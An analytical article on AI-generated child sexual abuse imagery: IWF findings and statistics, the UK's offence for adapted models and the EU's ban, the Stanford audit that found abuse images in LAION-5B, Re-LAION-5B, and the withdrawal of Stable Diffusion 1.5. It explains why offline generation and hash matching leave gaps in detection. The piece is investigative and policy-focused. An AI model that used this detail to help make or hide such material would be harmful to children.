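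Pictures of wholly invented children are a harder case. The IWF's main concern with them is that police may spend time searching for a child who does not exist instead of a real one. Ian Critchley, who led on child protection for Britain's police chiefs, said in the press release that victim-identification officers were already feeling the effect. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of abuse are synthetic. Both problems arise only with realistic pictures and are a good reason to treat such pictures like photographs.

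The evidence that viewing such images leads people to abuse children is weaker. In her foreword to the 2023 report, the IWF's chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, cited a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 37% of respondents had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. The survey concerned CSAM in general and cannot separate the effect of viewing from inclinations that people already had. The evidence that synthetic images will replace real ones is no stronger. On the forums the IWF examined, the vast majority of the material was still photographic.

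Some posters also stress that they used no abuse images to train their models. Few of them could know whether the same was true of the base model, as the discovery of abuse material in LAION-5B showed two months later.

Offline generation is harder to police because no company sees the prompts or can report the user. Police can still catch people through shared images or device searches, but only after the images have been made.

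### From recommendations to law

The IWF made eight recommendations. It asked the Ministry of Justice to review the law, including the gap on manuals, and the government to consider letting the IWF inspect training datasets. It wanted search engines to stop listing fine-tuned models known to be linked to AI CSAM, and companies' terms and conditions to prohibit making such material. Such terms do little to stop anonymous users who run an open model at home. The most ambitious recommendation was for regulatory oversight of models before companies sell them or release them openly.

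Britain's main response so far targets the adapted models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which should include a LoRA file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

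This wording largely avoids the problem of proof that worried the IWF in 2023. Prosecutors have to show what the model was made or adapted for, and its training data would be only one kind of evidence for that. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they possessed. A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. That protects libraries such as Civitai and Hugging Face, but gives them little reason to search for illegal models. The UK government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, so releasing a general-purpose model remains legal even if others misuse it.

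The Act also extends the ban on manuals to pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, closing a gap the IWF had described as a low priority but easy to fix. It lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing, because a safety tester could otherwise commit the offence the Act creates. Companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release, and the IWF objects to this.

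Section 72 did not take effect at Royal Assent. Ministers must set its start date by regulations, and the first set brought only some provisions into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). On 25 August, the official online text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In October, bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reported that the government had made adapting and distributing such models illegal. This shows that Parliament had passed the offence, but not that it was in force, and it is unclear whether ministers have since set a date. Police guidance from the same month concerns the Act's separate offence for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images.

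The European Union has gone further in one respect by banning AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed it in March, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission had not proposed it.

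The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a ban on selling systems that are made for this purpose or that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The second part of the ban can cover a general-purpose model, which the British offence does not. Reasonable measures will be difficult to define for an open model, because users can remove a filter or fine-tune the model after release. The ban regulates products and does not criminalise the images themselves. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, AI CSAM is still legal in some member states, and a directive that would change this has not yet passed.

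### Later figures

The IWF's totals rose from 2024 to 2025 in some units and fell in others. Subtracting the other published figures from the two-year total of 15,036 gives the number of still images in 2024.

| Realistic AI CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down by a third |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 265-fold |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up by a seventh |

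AI-generated pictures were still only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The AI-generated videos were more severe than the pictures, with 65% of them in the most serious category. In the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 AI images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, which is slightly below the IWF's own figure. The half-year total is below the total for 2024, but 2026 will easily pass it if the pace continues.

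The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. A single large site, or a decision to search somewhere new, could explain much of the movement in still images, which fell by a third and then rose again. Extra searching is a much less plausible explanation for the rise in videos. Analysts were already looking for AI material in 2024, when they found almost 7,000 pictures and only 13 videos, and several open video models came out in 2025. The IWF's analysts also think that some people switched from making pictures to making videos, which would help explain the fall in still images.

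Better detection probably explains little of the rise, because AI images have become harder to recognise. Analysts used to rely on a polished look that many newer images lack, and they often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. Some AI images must therefore be getting counted as ordinary photographs.

In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom introduced rules requiring pornography sites to use hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. This method cannot detect a newly generated image until someone has found it and added its fingerprint to the list.

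Reports from children do not depend on where analysts search. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The number of reports per month roughly doubled, though some of the fakes may have involved ordinary photo editing, and more children may have heard of the service.

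## The Stanford finding of abuse material in LAION-5B

Until the end of 2023, hardly anyone knew whether Stable Diffusion had been trained on real abuse images. In June, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, examined how people had come to make CSAM with open models. Researchers mostly assumed that models produced such images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, then searched the training data itself. On 20 December, his *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B.

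### How LAION built the dataset

Each entry in LAION-5B has an image's web address, a caption, the image's height and width, and a few scores assigned by software. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept images that had alt text, the short description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture, and used that text as the caption. LAION then downloaded each image, used CLIP to score how well it matched its caption, and dropped the poor matches (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022). Just under six billion of some 50 billion candidates remained.

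LAION published the links and scores but no images, so developers who want to train a model have to download the pictures from the original websites. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that this took LAION about a week with ten machines. Two developers who download the pictures a year apart get somewhat different collections, because websites delete some in the meantime. After the Stanford report, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". That is true, but a link was enough to bring an illegal picture into a training set, since the download software follows billions of links and nobody looks at the pictures.

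LAION had expected some illegal material in the crawl and tried to remove it. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filters used for a smaller predecessor, and LAION referred to that account again in 2023. LAION used CLIP to guess which images were sexual, then removed those that also seemed to involve minors. Adult material stayed in the dataset with a tag. A hand-checked sample of 3,456 entries contained twelve sexual images, of which four had been tagged correctly and eight had been missed. Twelve images are too few for a reliable error rate, but Schuhmann was satisfied because sexual images made up less than 1% of the total, a share that would be up to 58 million images in LAION-5B.

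For LAION-5B the team trained a better detector, which was right about 96% of the time on a test set. They used it to tag images and let whoever trained a model decide whether to remove them. They advised using the dataset only for academic research. Stability AI had provided some of the computing for LAION-5B, and the Stable Diffusion models trained on parts of it were soon in commercial use.

None of these filters compared the images with the lists of known abuse material that child-protection organisations already kept. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that LAION could have removed all the known images during the crawl with help from such an organisation. This is the most serious criticism of LAION, because the method was standard on large social media platforms. LAION's leaders also knew of the risk. *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After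 Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2024) quotes LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, telling a researcher that LAION had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

### The audit

Hash matching compares fingerprints of the images, called hashes, so researchers do not have to look at the images themselves. The two main kinds of hash are cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash depends on every byte of the file, so saving the picture at a slightly different size gives an unrelated hash. This method produces almost no false matches but misses altered copies. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash. Thiel relied mainly on Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses perceptual hashes.

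The work began in September 2023 after a tip. Jones (2023) reports in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* that another researcher had become suspicious after reading some of the dataset's captions. Thiel's team found no matches in the first sample it tested. The team eventually examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

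The team sent links to Microsoft's service, which fetched the images and hashed them. They also compared cryptographic hashes with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Neither check can find an image that isn't on the lists, so the team also ran a classifier from Thorn, which estimates whether an unfamiliar picture is CSAM. Because classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching, the team passed suspicious links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material. The Centre's staff confirmed the matches where they could. The Stanford Internet Observatory's own researchers viewed no abuse content, according to its report *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

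404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed, but not all were false alarms. Thiel said that some were pictures in which the Canadian analysts could not judge a person's age. The Stanford report's best-known sentence states that anyone holding a downloaded copy of LAION-5B possesses "thousands of illegal images". Only about a thousand were validated, so "thousands" is plausible but depends on the suspected entries and on Thiel's view that the audit had missed a lot.

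He had good reasons for that view. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If those had led to abuse images as often as the working links did, the true number would be about 43% higher (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Thiel also expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures, which would raise the number further. The team had examined only about half a per cent of the dataset, and hash matching finds only images that someone has already reported. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

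The result cannot be scaled up to the full dataset, because the team chose to examine entries that seemed likely to be abuse material. The rest of the dataset must contain far fewer such images per million. LAION-5B is about 180 times as large as the part the team examined, so scaling up from 1,008 images would give a total of more than 180,000, which is too high.

### From the dataset to the models

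The validated links are about 0.000017% of LAION-5B, or one in 5.8 million. The audit measured only what the data contained, so it cannot show whether so small a share made any difference to the models. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the abuse images and comparing the results, and a direct comparison would involve generating illegal pictures.

A good alternative explanation for the models' abilities is that they can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore need no abuse images to produce AI CSAM. Thiel accepts this in his report. In the passage 404 Media quotes, he writes that the amount of CSAM does not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences the output" beyond the model's ability to combine concepts, though it "likely does still exert influence". That remaining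 influence is a reasonable guess, but the audit offers no evidence for it. Some press coverage was less careful. O'Brien and Hadero, for instance, stated as fact that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce such pictures.

Thiel worried more specifically about images that appeared in the dataset several times. A network that trains on many copies of a picture is more likely to learn its details, so it could be especially likely to reproduce the likenesses of the victims in those pictures. The tiny overall percentage is less reassuring here, because this risk depends on how often one picture recurs. But the audit did not test for such reproduction either.

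Stable Diffusion 1.5 was very probably trained on some abuse images. Its developers used the English-language part of LAION-5B, where LAION later found 788 matches to Thiel's hashes. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models were also trained on images LAION's detector had tagged as unsafe, which most needed removal. Nobody has published a list of the links that still worked when the developers downloaded the images, but probably more of them worked in 2022 than in late 2023.

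The finding is serious whatever its effect on the model's output, because the victims had a right not to have pictures of their abuse copied and reused. Deleting those pictures would not necessarily have made version 1.5 safe, since the training data would still have included adult images and pictures of children. To prevent a model from combining the two, a developer has to leave one of them out, and Stability AI chose to filter adult content for version 2.0. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) describes research by Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues, who found that broader filtering of training data still gives only limited protection.

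The finding does not directly show whether SDXL was trained on abuse images, because its training data are undisclosed. Stability AI told The Register that its models used "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B, whereas Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. If SDXL also used a filtered subset, the filter probably removed many of the abuse images along with the adult ones. Thiel complained to Hendrix that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training.

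He also expected people to treat the finding as a problem specific to open models, which he thought would be a mistake. He could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspected that other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI said it did not train on any LAION dataset, according to Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). That rules out these links as a source but does not show what else the company's crawlers collected.

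### Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. It initially announced "regular maintenance procedures" and planned to bring the datasets back in the second half of January, according to The Register. The work took eight months. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, and reported that it had removed 2,236 links to suspected CSAM.

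Public datasets usually keep a record of every change, so an update that removed only the illegal links would have produced a list of them. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first thought the links could simply be removed, but that this problem changed his mind. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the two versions does not identify the illegal ones. It also deleted all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children, although it could confirm only some of them.

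LAION searched for suspected CSAM by comparing cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images with lists from three partners, without opening any links. The hashes had been computed in early 2023 to protect users against tampering. The IWF's list also included some hashes of web addresses.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
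| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861. LAION gives the total as 2,236, presumably because some entries matched more than one list.

That is almost a thousand fewer than the 3,226 suspected entries in Thiel's audit, and the difference in method explains much of the gap. Thiel used perceptual hashes and a classifier, which can recognise altered copies and new images, whereas LAION needed an exact match. Even with the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, LAION found only 1,714 matches, so at least 45% of the hashes matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain why. Some websites may have resized or recompressed their pictures between the two times the hashes were computed, and LAION may have had no hash for pictures that were offline in early 2023. Some of Thiel's suspected entries may also have been legal pictures.

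LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links that lead to potential CSAM. It reasons that many of these links must be dead because the partner organisations constantly get known material taken down. This is correct for the links it matched, but it does not support LAION's claim that the figure "clearly refutes" estimates of many thousands. The method had just failed to match a large part of Thiel's list, and no list can include an image that nobody has reported. The IWF's 2.2 million hashes produced only 18 matches, so if LAION had worked with the IWF alone, it would have concluded that the dataset was almost clean. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre told Forbes, "if we're finding known CSAM in there, there's definitely unknown in there as well".

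The figure of 2,236 is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for the number of abuse images that LAION-5B originally linked to. Re-LAION-5B is still a considerable improvement, and LAION now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web first check it against such lists. LAION could not recall the copies of the old dataset that others had downloaded, so it could only urge their owners to switch to the new version or use it to clean their copies.

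### Who should have known first

LAION was angry about how it found out. It says it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the organisation responsible first and give it time to fix the fault, because publishing a weakness also informs people who would exploit it. LAION argues that the same practice should apply to datasets, and that the delay left harmful links available for longer than necessary.

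Thiel told Hendrix that the person who first came to the observatory had been unable to get anyone to act. He did not say who that person had complained to, so LAION may never have heard about it. Thiel's own team reported the links they found to the American and Canadian centres, which could ask websites to remove the pictures. Removing the pictures deals with the source of the problem, whereas taking down LAION's copy of the list would have left everyone else's copies in circulation.

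The two accounts do not contradict each other, and LAION is probably right on the narrow question of advance notice. 404 Media had the study before publication, which fits LAION's complaint that journalists knew first. LAION took the datasets down within a day, so a private warning would probably have had the same effect sooner. Thiel could reasonably have feared that LAION would dispute the findings or play them down, but giving a week's notice would have done him little harm. None of this affects the findings. LAION thanked Thiel in the same post and used his hashes to clean the dataset.

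### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models, which LAION's takedown did not affect. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible. He estimated there were thousands of them. The case for withdrawal doesn't depend on whether the abuse images changed what the model can do. The report called 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and Thiel told Hendrix that it sometimes produced naked women even when the prompt asked for clothes.

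It was not clear who should act. Stability AI told The Register that it had not released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had disagreed with Runway's decision to do so. Hugging Face hosted the model but hadn't made it. Richardson also asked whether a model trained on illegal material is itself illegal. If it were, the companies might have been forced to act, but nobody had settled the question.

The model remained available for eight months. In August 2024 a group of AI safety researchers asked Hugging Face, Civitai and Runway why people could still download it. According to their IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), Hugging Face did not answer directly and Runway did not answer. The model had been downloaded from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator there, though many of those downloads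 were probably made automatically by servers. It disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset.

Hugging Face said that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it and, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer maintained. The researchers saw the removal as a response to their questions. The timing supports their view, but Runway never confirmed it, and its statement did not mention child safety.

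The practical effect was small. Civitai still offered 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. The site's spokesperson told the researchers that Civitai did not know what data 1.5 had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. The claim not to know is hard to excuse, since the Stanford report had been public for eight months and had named both the model and the dataset. People who had already downloaded 1.5 could keep using it with all the LoRAs made for it, as Richardson had acknowledged ("We can't take that back") to O'Brien and Hadero when the report came out.
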